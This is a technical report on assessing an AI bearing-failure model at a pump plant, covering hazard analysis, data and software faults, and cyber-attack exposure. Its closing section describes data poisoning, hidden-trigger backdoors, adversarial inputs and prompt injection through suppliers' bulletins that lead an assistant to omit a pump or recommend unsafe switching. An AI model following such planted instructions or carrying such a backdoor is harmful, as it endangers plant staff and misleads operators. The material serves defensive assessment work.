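| Lack of fairness and equality | Is the model less accurate on the standby pump, which runs less and supplied fewer records? |
| Model uncertainty | Does a score look equally certain when the vibration pattern is new to the model? |
| Inappropriate trust | Would the planner still question a healthy score after two years without a missed fault? |

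The prompt about fairness is useful for the pumps because it leads to a question about uneven accuracy, although people usually raise fairness when a model treats groups of people differently.

### STPA: starting from losses

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) assumes that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, gives the example of a spacecraft lander with sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. As the legs unfolded during the descent, they set off the sensors. The software's requirements did not mention these false signals, and engineers had chosen to start the software early to spread the load on the processor, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

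STPA has four steps. The team defines the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could cause those actions. For the pumps, the losses might be injury, a release of dangerous material and lost production. The hazard is that the process runs without enough cooling.

The control structure shows who or what gives orders and what information comes back. At the pump plant, the planner orders a service and technicians carry it out. The planner learns about the bearings from the model's scores and the technicians' monthly readings. A manager above the planner sets the budget and the production schedule. The model gives no orders, so the drawing shows it as part of the planner's feedback. If the model's scores rescheduled services automatically, the model would become a controller and the team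 would have to redraw the structure.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the planner's order to service the duty pump, they might be:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The planner does not order a service while the bearing is failing |
| The controller takes the action and it creates a hazard | The planner orders a service while the standby pump is out of order |
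| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Technicians open the pump before the planner has checked that a spare is in stock |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The planner closes the job before technicians have tested the new bearing |

#### Deferring maintenance while the bearing is failing

The first unsafe action in the table is the most important for the bearing model. A full statement of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. Here, the planner (controller) does not give (type of error) the order to service the duty pump (action) while its bearing is failing (context), which could leave the process without enough cooling (hazard). Naming the planner leads the team to ask what the planner knew and why waiting seemed reasonable.

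Thomas's (2024) introduction to STPA describes a controller as having beliefs about the process, formed partly from feedback, and a way of choosing actions based on those beliefs. The team can therefore look for causes in the feedback, the planner's beliefs and its decision. It should also consider cases in which the planner gives the right order but the bearing fails anyway, since these lead to the same hazard.

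| Where the cause lies | What happens | Possible safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | A replacement sensor halves the readings and the model scores the bearing as healthy | Technicians check the scale against a known vibration after every sensor change |
| Model | The bearing has a type of damage that is missing from the training records | A fixed alarm with its own sensor backs up the model |
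| Display | The historian stops on Friday and the planner still sees Friday's score on Monday | The screen shows the age of each score and removes old ones |
| Planner's beliefs | The planner thinks a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the bearing's life remains | The developer and the planner agree on a written definition of the score |
| Planner's decision | The score falls but the planner waits for a production run to finish | A safety engineer must approve any delay once the score falls below a set limit |
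| Carrying out the order | The planner orders the service but the spare does not arrive | The planner checks overdue jobs every weekday |
| Bearing | Bad grease ruins the bearing over a weekend | The plant keeps the standby pump ready and uses grease from a different batch in it |

The model gives a wrong score in only the first two rows. The other five could happen even with a perfectly accurate model, so an assessment that covered only the software would miss most of this table. In several rows, the planner can also mistake a lack of information for good news. The team could require the screen to show "unknown" whenever a score is missing, old or based on readings outside the operating range, and the planner to arrange a manual check in those cases.

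STPA does not show what goes wrong inside the model. From the second row, the team can see that an unfamiliar type of damage could lead to a missed detection, but not which types the model would miss.

### Using experiments to fill the gap

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with experiments. They adapted STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Their test case was a simulated delivery drone that had to fly through a forest and land. Because they could not read the drone's decision rules from its neural network, they divided its mission into three parts: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they listed the unsafe actions, such as turning too late or too little. They then tested that part in different conditions and used the recorded flight paths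 to find out what had gone wrong.

With one tree in its path, the drone succeeded in every flight in still air and at a wind speed of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees in still air, the drone succeeded in 90% of flights. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too large or too small. Testing only with one tree in still air would have revealed none of these failures.

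The evidence does not justify the researchers' conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, including winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. They had defined flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone did that even with a single tree and no wind. The still-air result also came from only 20 flights, and 20 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 14%. The researchers planned further training with more wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report whether it helped. They acknowledged that their method is not guaranteed to find every dangerous scenario, and that a simulation may leave out problems that occur in real flight.

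The experiment is still a good example of how to connect a hazard analysis to testing. For the bearing model, the team could turn each scenario in the STPA table into a test of whether the model's score changes. For example, they could halve the readings from bearings known to have failed.

### Comparing and combining the methods

Comparisons of these methods give mixed results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods produced similar results for a system that helps cars avoid collisions. By contrast, Teikari's 2014 review of hazard analysis methods for the Finnish research centre VTT reported that, in some systems, STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed. For systems in which several software-intensive parts interact, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements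 generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, in which a team considers how each function could fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that, for the most capable general-purpose AI models, STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

These findings can all be true. A good FMEA team may record an unsafe interaction even though the method does not direct them to look for it. The result of a comparison therefore depends on the people and the system as well as the method.

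Counting hazards is also not enough to compare two methods, because the count depends on whether similar hazards are merged. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a modified form of STPA on an AI application that recommends hiking trails. They identified 1,159 hazards, then reduced them to 50 by merging similar ones. A fair comparison requires matching the two methods' lists item by item and checking which important hazards appear on only one of them.

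The work involved in STPA also grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions. Four types of unsafe action for each control action would produce 80 entries, and four types of scenario for each of those entries would produce 320.

For the bearing model, it makes sense to start with a small STPA of the decision to service or defer, to find out which people and information flows matter. The team could then use HAZOP on the two flows into and out of the model, and FMEA on the sensors, historian and network equipment. The AI prompts belong with the HAZOP of the score, where the ordinary guidewords help least. A team with little time should skip the separate FMEA of standard equipment, since it is the part most likely to repeat work the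 plant has already done.

If the AI issued commands directly, the team would need to extend the STPA to every command.

### Language models as assistants

Several groups have used large language models to speed up STPA. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, lists of losses and hazards, and some worked examples, then asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful and one correct but useless.

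The second result is less impressive than it looks, because 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from other systems, which the researchers had included in the prompt. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. One of them described a satellite communication error that prevented the collection of scientific data, which seems unlikely to help somebody analysing aircraft brakes. Without the 22, only 27 useful scenarios remain. The wheel-brake example also comes from a public handbook, so the model may have seen it in training, as the researchers acknowledge. They cite two earlier studies in which about half or fewer of the outputs were correct.

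More importantly, the test measured how many of the model's suggestions were good but not how many important hazards it missed, so a list of 50 good suggestions could still omit the most important hazard.

*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of language models on a nuclear plant's protection system. The researchers, from Idaho National Laboratory and North Carolina State University, first gave GPT-4o a simple diagram of a car's emergency brakes, which it interpreted correctly. When they gave it a detailed diagram of the protection system, it made several errors where components had multiple connections. The distance between arrows and boxes on the page also affected its answers.

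The researchers got better results when they gave the model a dictionary of components and symbols and added a few parts of the diagram at a time. With this help, the model correctly described one channel of the protection system. Their procedure also has a person check the output at two points. The check of the control structure is especially important because if the diagram is missing an arrow, the analysis can omit every unsafe action that depends on it, and a reviewer who sees only the finished tables may never notice the omission.

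Newer models have surpassed the ones used in these studies, so the reported error rates may be out of date. But even a better model can't account for a local habit, such as a planner never checking scores on Fridays, unless somebody includes it in the input.

The main attraction of using a model is speed. Hong and colleagues analysed all 145 losses for their hiking application in a few minutes and for less than two dollars. But the amount of material soon became unmanageable, and they warned that people might rely too heavily on the model or do a superficial analysis.

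At the pump plant, the team should write its own list before looking at one from a language model. Otherwise, people may spend the meeting correcting the model's draft and stop thinking about what it leaves out. The model can then suggest additions, and the team can record which ones it accepted and why. The company should also decide whether to send diagrams of its control systems to an outside service.

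### Can a list of hazards be complete?

A hazard analysis never shows a team that it has found every hazard. The team can fill in every cell of the table and still miss a hazard because its drawing of the system left out a person, a supplier or a connection. The IET warns that parts of a system can interact and cause accidents that the formal analysis did not identify. The problem is worse with a learned model because nobody can list all the inputs it would get wrong.

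A structured method can at least make some gaps visible. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal way to build scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for completeness and find gaps. For example, a reviewer can see that the table for the planner's decision has no scenario about feedback, which would be harder to notice in notes from an open discussion. But this only checks the scenarios against the team's own model of the system, so if the team left the grease supplier out of the model, the table won't show that it is missing.

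Using two teams provides another check. Suppose one team finds 12 causes of a missed detection and another finds 10, with eight causes on both lists. Together they have found 14. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a total of 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, which suggests that about one cause is still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every cause was equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If both teams used the same drawing, they probably missed the same things, so the true total is probably higher. A small overlap is therefore a strong sign that the search is incomplete, but two teams can find mostly the same causes and still miss others.

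Adelard suggests that companies set criteria for whether an analysis covers enough of the possible AI pathologies and of how people actually use the system. This is difficult while the list of pathologies is unfinished, because a company could report that it had considered every item on its list, but not what share of all possible pathologies the list contains.

The most convincing reply is that the plant does not need a complete list of causes to protect itself. The bearing model produces one score for each pump, which can be too high, too low, missing, late or attached to the wrong pump, and there are few other possibilities. The team can study how each of these errors would affect the plant without knowing every cause. A fixed alarm with its own sensor could catch a failing bearing whether the model missed it because of a bad conversion, unfamiliar damage or something nobody had considered.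 This works because the output is simple. It would be much harder for a language model that writes maintenance instructions, which could be wrong in many more ways.

The argument also depends on the safeguards being independent of the causes the team has missed. The team should therefore put more effort into checking that independence than into adding another fifty causes to the table.

The team should also decide when to repeat the analysis. Adelard suggests basing this on the system's uncertainty and complexity and the risk from incorrect behaviour. For the bearing model, the later changes listed in the task description would be reasonable triggers. It would also be reasonable to repeat the analysis after news of a missed failure at another plant that uses the same product, or after a decision to cancel the monthly vibration round, even though neither changes the software.

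## Finding faults in input data and software

A hazard analysis lists faults that could exist, and the team then has to find out which ones do before anybody relies on the AI. For the bearing model, the list includes a wrong conversion, a stalled historian and swapped cables. Faults like these come from wear, repairs and programming mistakes, and many produce readings that look normal. An intruder could cause some of these errors deliberately, but finding out how takes a different kind of search.

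### From the sensor to the planner's screen

The most direct method is to follow one measurement through the system and ask at each stage what could alter it. At the pump plant, the team would start at the bearing and finish at the planner's screen. The sensors report vibration as the speed at which the bearing housing moves back and forth, in millimetres per second (mm/s). The plant's computers store each signal under a name called a tag.

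| Stage | Accidental fault | How it would show | Check before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Sticks, reads too high or too low, or adds noise | A flat line, a constant gap from the technicians' readings, or scatter on a steady pump | Test the sensor on a known vibration, then compare it with a handheld reading at the pump |
| Cable and tag | Readings arrive under the other pump's name, or in inches per second | A stopped pump seems to vibrate, or values are 25.4 times too small | Stop one pump and see which signal drops |
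| Clock | Readings carry the wrong time | Vibration rises before the pump starts | Note when a pump starts and find that moment in the historian |
| Historian | Loses short peaks or fills gaps with old values | Straight lines between stored points | Compare raw readings with the stored ones |
| Preparation of inputs | The live program treats readings differently from the training program | Two different results from one raw record | Run the same raw records through both programs |
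| Model software | Crashes, or changes its results after an update | Scores stop changing, or old records get new scores | Replay a fixed set of records after every update |
| Screen | Keeps an old score | Possibly nothing | Stop the model and watch the screen |

*Data Architecture and Analytics Requirements for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (Agarwal, Joe and colleagues, 2022) describes data from cooling-water pumps at the Salem nuclear plant in the United States. The plant records bearing temperatures once a minute and the pumps' inlet pressure every 12 hours, while wireless sensors record vibration in bursts of 3.2 seconds. With one burst an hour, the sensors measure a pump's vibration less than 0.1% of the time. At 512 samples a second, they also cannot capture vibration faster than 256 cycles a second. Faster vibration is lost if a filter removes it before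 sampling, and otherwise appears in the data as a false, slower vibration. An assessor should ask whether the first signs of bearing damage lie above that limit.

The Salem vibration sensors stamp their readings in Coordinated Universal Time. If a plant on the US east coast keeps its maintenance records in local time, a program that joins the two datasets without converting the times will place each repair four or five hours away from the matching vibration readings. This error hardly matters for a bearing that wears out over weeks, but it could ruin a comparison of readings just before and after a pump starts.

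Data historians often save space by storing a reading only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.5 mm/s, vibration can rise from 4.0 to 4.4 mm/s while the historian still shows 4.0. A steady pump and a dead sensor leave the same flat line, unless the historian also stores a regular signal that shows the sensor is working.

Missing readings need similar care, because software has to put something in their place. A zero looks like a perfectly smooth bearing. Repeating the last value hides any change since then, and an average of past readings usually looks normal. All three make a worn bearing look healthier than it is, so marking the reading as missing is safer.

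### A sensor that loses a fifth of its gain

Suppose an alarm sounds when a sensor on a bearing reads 5.0 mm/s, and the sensor loses 20% of its gain (the ratio of its output to the true vibration). When the bearing vibrates at 6.0 mm/s, the sensor reads 0.8 × 6.0 = 4.8 mm/s and no alarm sounds.

More generally, a sensor with gain g and a constant error (bias) b reports a true vibration v as

reading = g × v + b

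An alarm with threshold T therefore sounds only when v reaches (T − b) ÷ g. With a threshold of 5.0 mm/s, a gain of 0.8 and no bias, that is 5.0 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25 mm/s. If the sensor had full gain but always read 0.5 mm/s too low, the alarm would sound only at 5.5 mm/s.

If the vibration grows by 0.25 mm/s a day, the lost gain delays the alarm by five days. If the bearing seizes ten days after the vibration passes 5.0 mm/s, the alarm comes only five days before the failure. A spare takes a week to arrive, so the alarm counts as a missed detection.

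A check for impossible values would not find this fault, because 4.8 mm/s is an ordinary reading. Technicians would find the gap if they took a handheld measurement at the same spot and under the same load. A sudden loss of gain is also detectable, because the reading drops by a fifth although nobody has worked on the pump. Worn bearings do not recover without repair, so the software should flag unexplained improvements as well as deterioration. A slow loss is harder to notice. If the true vibration rises from 4.8 to 6.0 mm/s while the gain falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the reading is 4.8 mm/s at both the start and the end.

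The formula works for a fixed alarm but not for the bearing model. Some programs divide each vibration record by its own average strength before passing it to a model. This cancels out the lost gain but also removes the information about how strong the vibration is. With other kinds of preparation, the error reaches the model in full, and someone has to run the model to find out how the error affects the score.

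### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

In December 2005, a stuck sensor contributed to an explosion and a five-day fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. According to *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in England and Wales, petrol was flowing into a storage tank when the tank's gauge stopped registering the rising level at 3.05 am. All three of the gauge's alarms depended on the same reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to overflow at 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring more than 40 people.

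The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. At other times contractors came, but they never properly identified the cause. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level disagreed with the filling data. Such a check could have worked quickly. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour before the flow rose to 900. Even at the lower rate, ten minutes of filling would add about 92 cubic metres, or 1.5% of the tank's capacity, if no petrol left the tank. But the supervisors had no independent flow reading for that pipeline, and tanks sometimes supplied tankers while they were filling, so new software might not have been enough without extra data on these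 flows.

Engineers call this cross-check data reconciliation. They use physical rules, such as the balance between what flows into a tank and what flows out, to test whether measurements agree. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the method needs other measurements that determine the same quantity, and that most methods assume steady operation. A leaking pipe, as well as a bad sensor, can make measurements disagree. No such balance determines how much a bearing should vibrate, although its temperature may give a hint. For the pumps, a second vibration sensor with its own conversion would be a more direct check.

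### Defects in the training records

Training records pass through many of the same stages as live readings, so old faults can remain in them. The gauge on a tank at Buncefield stuck 14 times. If nobody had marked those readings as faults, a model trained on the tank's records might have learned that a flat reading during filling was normal.

The pump plant also has few records of bearing failures, because it used to replace its bearings every year and few of them failed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar shortage at Salem, which had 174,413 hour-long records of healthy operation but only 417 of a failed bellmouth, the flared inlet of a pump. Those 417 records cover about 17 days, and many may come from the same failure.

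The researchers therefore studied a more common fault, river debris blocking the condenser. They trained six types of model on five groups of pumps, tested them on a sixth group, and varied the number of healthy records per fault record. The table gives the median recall, the share of real fault records that a model detects.

| Type of model | 1 healthy record per fault record | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
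| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees combined) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Bayesian classifier | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours (compares a reading with similar past ones) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Single decision tree | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The single decision tree had the highest recall on balanced data, but it tended to label everything healthy when there were five healthy records for each fault record. A model that labels everything healthy is still 83% accurate on data with those proportions, even though it detects no faults. These results are medians over many settings of each model, and a well-chosen tree might do better. But five to one is a mild imbalance compared with the data for the failed bellmouth, where Salem had about 418 healthy records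 for every faulty one.

Walker and colleagues say they chose recall to reduce false alarms, but recall measures missed faults. A model could raise a false alarm every hour and still have perfect recall. An assessor should also ask for precision, which is the share of warnings that are correct.

Developers can include extra examples of rare faults, and Adelard suggests this where missing a fault would be dangerous. But copying the same 417 records does not teach a model any new kind of failure, and it can cause more false alarms.

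Wrong labels are harder to find than missing failures. At Salem, the researchers used maintenance work orders to estimate when each fault began and ended. A work order usually starts when somebody notices a problem. If a bearing deteriorates for three weeks before that, a developer who relies on the order's date will label about 500 hourly records as healthy. The model should learn from those records to give early warning. To check the labels, technicians who know the pumps could relabel a sample without seeing the original labels, and the team could count the disagreements.

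Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing, but Adelard warns that this cannot reveal a defect common to both parts. If the old sensors always read 20% low, the test will not show it. A random split can also put neighbouring hours from one failure into both parts, which makes the test too easy. Walker and colleagues found very little difference between the training and test data after a random split, but large differences when they held back whole groups of pumps. A plant with only two pumps could hold back whole failures instead, and ask the supplier for records from other sites.

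### Errors in the software around the model

Developers often write one program to prepare the training records and another to prepare live readings. Suppose the training program subtracts the average vibration in the training records, 2.0 mm/s, and divides by their typical spread, 1.0 mm/s. A reading of 6.0 mm/s becomes 4.0, far above normal. If the live program subtracts the average of the past week instead, a bearing that has vibrated at 6.0 mm/s all week comes out as zero, which is exactly normal. Each program looks reasonable on its own and neither crashes, so the team would find the difference only by running the same records through both.

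Updates to software libraries, the ready-made code that developers reuse, can also cause errors by changing how a calculation works. Adelard notes that even the order of the training data can significantly affect a model, so retraining it from the same records may not reproduce the old results. The company should therefore keep the exact model file it tested and a list of the software versions used with it.

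CISA and its partners list mismatched data formats and communication protocols as a risk of AI in OT, but the effects they describe are higher maintenance costs and difficulties with recovery. This understates the problem, because a format mismatch can also cause a missed detection, as the half-size vibration readings did.

### The lost alarms of the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across parts of the northeastern United States and Canada. Earlier that afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had failed without the operators knowing. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation, dates the failure to shortly after 2.14 pm. The control system kept collecting valid data, but no new alarms appeared on the screens or in the log, and the system could not warn anyone that the alarm software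 had failed.

At 2.32, another company phoned about a power line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. The main server failed at 2.41 and its backup at 2.54. The system paged an IT engineer, and IT staff worked on the problem, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room understood that the computers were not working properly. The operators relied on outdated information to dismiss warnings from outside.

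The cause was a race condition, a bug that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. GE Energy, which supplied the software, told The Register (2004) that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data at the same time, within a window of milliseconds. In Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout*, a FirstEnergy spokesman said the fault "had never evidenced itself until that day".

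Bad input data disabled a second system that afternoon. MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in the region, used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a mathematical model of the grid. At about 12.15, the program reported a large mismatch. One power line was out of service, but nobody had yet linked its status to the program, which still treated the line as working. An analyst corrected the entry but forgot to set the program to run automatically every five minutes again, and went to lunch. When staff restarted the automatic runs at about 2.40, the program failed again because another line's status was not linked to it. It returned to full automatic operation at 4.04, two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

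### Which lessons apply to learned models

At both Buncefield and FirstEnergy, people took the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong. A planner could make the same mistake with the bearing model. The team can test for this by stopping the model, the historian and the network link in turn and checking the planner's screen each time. If the last healthy score stays on the screen, the plant needs a timer that removes old scores and alerts somebody. The timer should run on a separate computer, since FirstEnergy lost both its main server and the backup. It should also check that each score comes from new readings, because part of a system can keep running after another part has stopped.

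NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report from the North American body for grid reliability, traces the causes to decisions by people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. So somebody at the pump plant should log every sensor fault, including those that technicians fix in a minute, and have the authority to stop using the scores when faults recur.

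Other methods work less well for a learned model. GE Energy could trace the lost alarms to a coding error, but a learned model can be wrong even when its code has no errors. The state estimator reported a mismatch when its inputs contradicted the equations of the grid. An ordinary bearing model has no such equations, so it will produce a score from contradictory readings unless somebody adds a check.

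A tester could also have checked each Buncefield alarm just below and just above its set level, but Adelard points out that testers may not be able to identify such limits in a learned model. Some models produce a confidence value with each output, but Adelard advises against relying on these values because there is little evidence linking them to the chance that the output is correct.

### Fault injection

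Fault injection means feeding known errors into a copy of the system and recording what happens. GE Energy used a form of it to reproduce the 2003 bug in its laboratory. The engineers added delays to the code while feeding it alarm inputs, slowing it enough for the two processes to collide. They identified the bug about eight weeks after the blackout, but a company can run such a test before it installs a system.

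For the bearing model, the team needs records of bearings that failed, from outside the training data. They first run the unaltered records and note when each warning comes. Then they introduce one error, run the records again and compare the results. They should decide beforehand what counts as an acceptable response:

| Injected error | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| The gain falls by 5%, 10% and so on up to 50% | The warning still leaves a week to get a spare, or the screen shows "unknown" |
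| The reading freezes while the pump runs | The screen shows "unknown" within an hour |
| Readings arrive three days late | The screen shows their true age and removes the score |
| The two pumps' tags change places | The system reports that a stopped pump seems to vibrate |
| The model program stops | The old score disappears and somebody receives an alert |

The team should introduce each error as early in the chain as possible. If they alter the numbers just before they reach the model, the test skips the programs that convert and prepare the data, where some of the most likely faults are. They should also repeat a few tests physically, for example by unplugging a sensor, because the equipment may not respond the same way to a simulated fault.

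Suppose the model gives at least a week's warning for 18 failed bearings, but for only 11 of them after the sensor loses 20% of its gain. Nothing else has changed, so the team can attribute the seven lost warnings to the faulty sensor. They could then add a second sensor or a stricter calibration check. If the model still gave at least a week's warning for all 18, that would be encouraging, but at 95% confidence the fault could still prevent up to about 15% of such warnings, even if the 18 bearings were typical.

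The team should test many sizes of error, because learned models can respond irregularly. When Walker and colleagues doubled the share of healthy records, the recall of their nearest-neighbours model rose from 0.81 to 0.91, but when they tripled it, recall fell to 0.71. They changed the training records, so their experiment does not show how any of the six models would respond to a sensor that fails after training. A company has to measure that on its own system.

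Injected faults are often simpler than real ones. A loose sensor might stop detecting fast vibration but still detect slow vibration, and multiplying every reading by 0.8 doesn't reproduce that. Recordings from sensors that failed make better tests, if the plant has kept them. Adelard also wants the training data to cover sensor failure, noise and drift, so developers may add simulated faults to it. If the tests repeat the same faults, a pass may show only that the model has learned to recognise the simulation. The assessor should reserve some types of fault for testing and not tell the developers which ones.

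## Finding exposure to cyber-attack and adversarial inputs

A replacement sensor that accidentally halves the vibration readings will halve all of them, every day, until somebody notices. An intruder who wants the bearing to fail can be more selective. They could wait until technicians have the standby pump open, alter only the readings that show wear, and delete the record of the change. A team that injects common faults one at a time will not learn how the plant copes with such an attack, because an attacker looks for the worst combination of faults at the worst moment. The search for deliberate causes therefore starts by asking who has the access to change something that affects the scores, and what they could achieve by changing it.

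### Mapping what an attacker could reach

The team can reuse its trace of one measurement from the sensor to the planner's screen. It then adds whatever reaches the AI from elsewhere, such as old records, software updates and documents. For the pump plant, the map might look like this:

| What an attacker could reach | Who can normally change it | What a change could do | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
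| Training data | Historian administrators, the supplier's data staff | Teach the model that one kind of wear is normal | Who can edit old readings and labels, and whether an untouched copy exists |
| Model file | The supplier, anyone with an administrator's account on the server | Swap in a model that scores worn bearings as healthy | Whether the file matches the version the team tested |
| Suppliers and updates | The supplier, its cloud host, the writers of its software libraries | Bring altered software into the plant under a trusted name | Who approves an update, and whether the plant can refuse or reverse it |
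| Live sensor data | Anyone with access to the sensor network or historian | Hide wear, or invent it | Whether a second instrument reports on the same bearing by a separate route |
| Link to plant controls | Anyone who takes over the AI's server | Use the server as a route to the controllers | Which connections the server can open |
| Text that a language model reads | Anyone who can send the plant an email or a bulletin | Slip instructions to the model | Which outside text reaches it, and what it is allowed to do |

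The team can check the model file by recording its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The team should also test the connections, because a network diagram shows only the intended ones.

Permission to read operating data also creates risk. CISA warns that a central store of this data can help an attacker plan a more damaging attack. For example, two years of maintenance records would show when the pump plant usually has its standby pump out of service.

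Suppliers deserve particular attention because a change at one supplier can affect many customers. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, includes data labelling, data-preparation code, cloud services and update channels in the AI supply chain. It also describes "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval. If a technician pastes vibration readings into a public chatbot for a second opinion, the map should include that chatbot even though nobody bought it.

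CISA recommends that plants push data out to an AI system, so that the AI has no persistent connection into the OT network. This protects the controllers from a compromised AI server, but a false score could still lead to bearing damage if the planner acts on it. An attacker who controls the planner's office computer could change the displayed score without accessing the model or the OT network.

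### Four kinds of attack

People use "attack on AI" for several things that need very different access.

| Attack | Access it needs | Possible effect on the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intrusion | An account or a software flaw that lets the attacker into a computer | The attacker replaces the model, alters scores or moves on to other equipment |
| Data poisoning | The ability to change training data, perhaps months before installation | The model never learns to recognise one kind of wear |
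| Adversarial input | The ability to change live readings, plus some knowledge of how the model responds | The model scores one worn bearing as healthy |
| Prompt injection | The ability to put text where a language model will read it | A maintenance assistant leaves the duty pump off the planner's list |

Poisoning can be very hard to find by testing. In one form, a hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker prepares training examples so that the model works normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. Tests that lack the pattern won't reveal the backdoor, so controlling who can edit the training records is more useful than running another round of accuracy tests.

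Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* cites research in which poisoning 0.01% of a dataset, for about $60, was enough to do serious damage. That research concerned huge datasets from the public web. A plant's private records are harder to reach, but there are fewer of them. In a set of 10,000 vibration records, 0.01% is a single record. If a set includes only 20 failed bearings, somebody could remove a whole type of failure from the data by relabelling two or three.

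An adversarial input exploits a model that nobody has tampered with. If x is the true set of readings and f(x) is the model's verdict, the attacker looks for altered readings x′ that solve

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the size of the alteration. In other words, the attacker wants the smallest change that reverses the verdict. For a fixed alarm the answer is obvious. If the alarm sounds at 5.0 mm/s and the bearing vibrates at 6.0, somebody has to take more than 1.0 mm/s off the reading. A learned model has no such stated limit and may change its verdict after tiny alterations to many values at once, so testers have to search for the margin.

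Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text. The bearing model takes only numbers, so it isn't exposed to it. But if the plant adds an assistant that reads work orders and suppliers' bulletins and drafts the planner's weekly list, anyone who can get a bulletin into the system can try to influence the list without a password. Thapa and colleagues describe a more serious scenario, in which an attacker compromises a document source used by an electricity operator's assistant. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure, and a tired operator accepts it.

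The team can test whether the assistant follows instructions hidden in documents by planting a harmless one in a trial document, such as a request to add a particular word to the summary. Filters may stop some hidden instructions, but it is safer to assume others will get through and to limit what the assistant can do. An assistant that can close work orders needs much more scrutiny than one that can only draft a list.

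### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and their partners organised their voluntary guidance on AI in OT around four principles. The principles are that companies should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the particular OT task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The guidance lists ten risks:

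- attacks on the AI's data, models or software
- poor data
- drift
- decisions that nobody can explain
- alarm errors that distract operators
- difficulty in proving compliance with regulations
- over-dependence on the AI
- poor compatibility with existing equipment
- added complexity
- unreliable output, including invented information

Only the first item on the list is mainly about attackers, so the list cannot replace an attack-surface map. For more detail, CISA refers companies to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Carroll suggests using ATLAS together with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that also includes unintentional failures. Both can remind a team of risks it might overlook, but neither covers site-specific details such as who can log in to the pump plant's historian.

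CISA says owners should ask vendors for a contract that spells out the AI features, a list of the software components and where the models run, and notice of any sign that the AI can give improper advice. It also says they should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and ask for a policy on how the vendor uses the plant's data and the ability to switch AI features off. The notice about improper advice is especially valuable for the bearing model, because another customer may be the first to discover a failure that the model missed.

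CISA wants infrastructure owners to keep control of their data, log the AI's inputs and outputs, give the AI its own identity in those logs, and limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They should also add attacks on the AI to their incident response plans.

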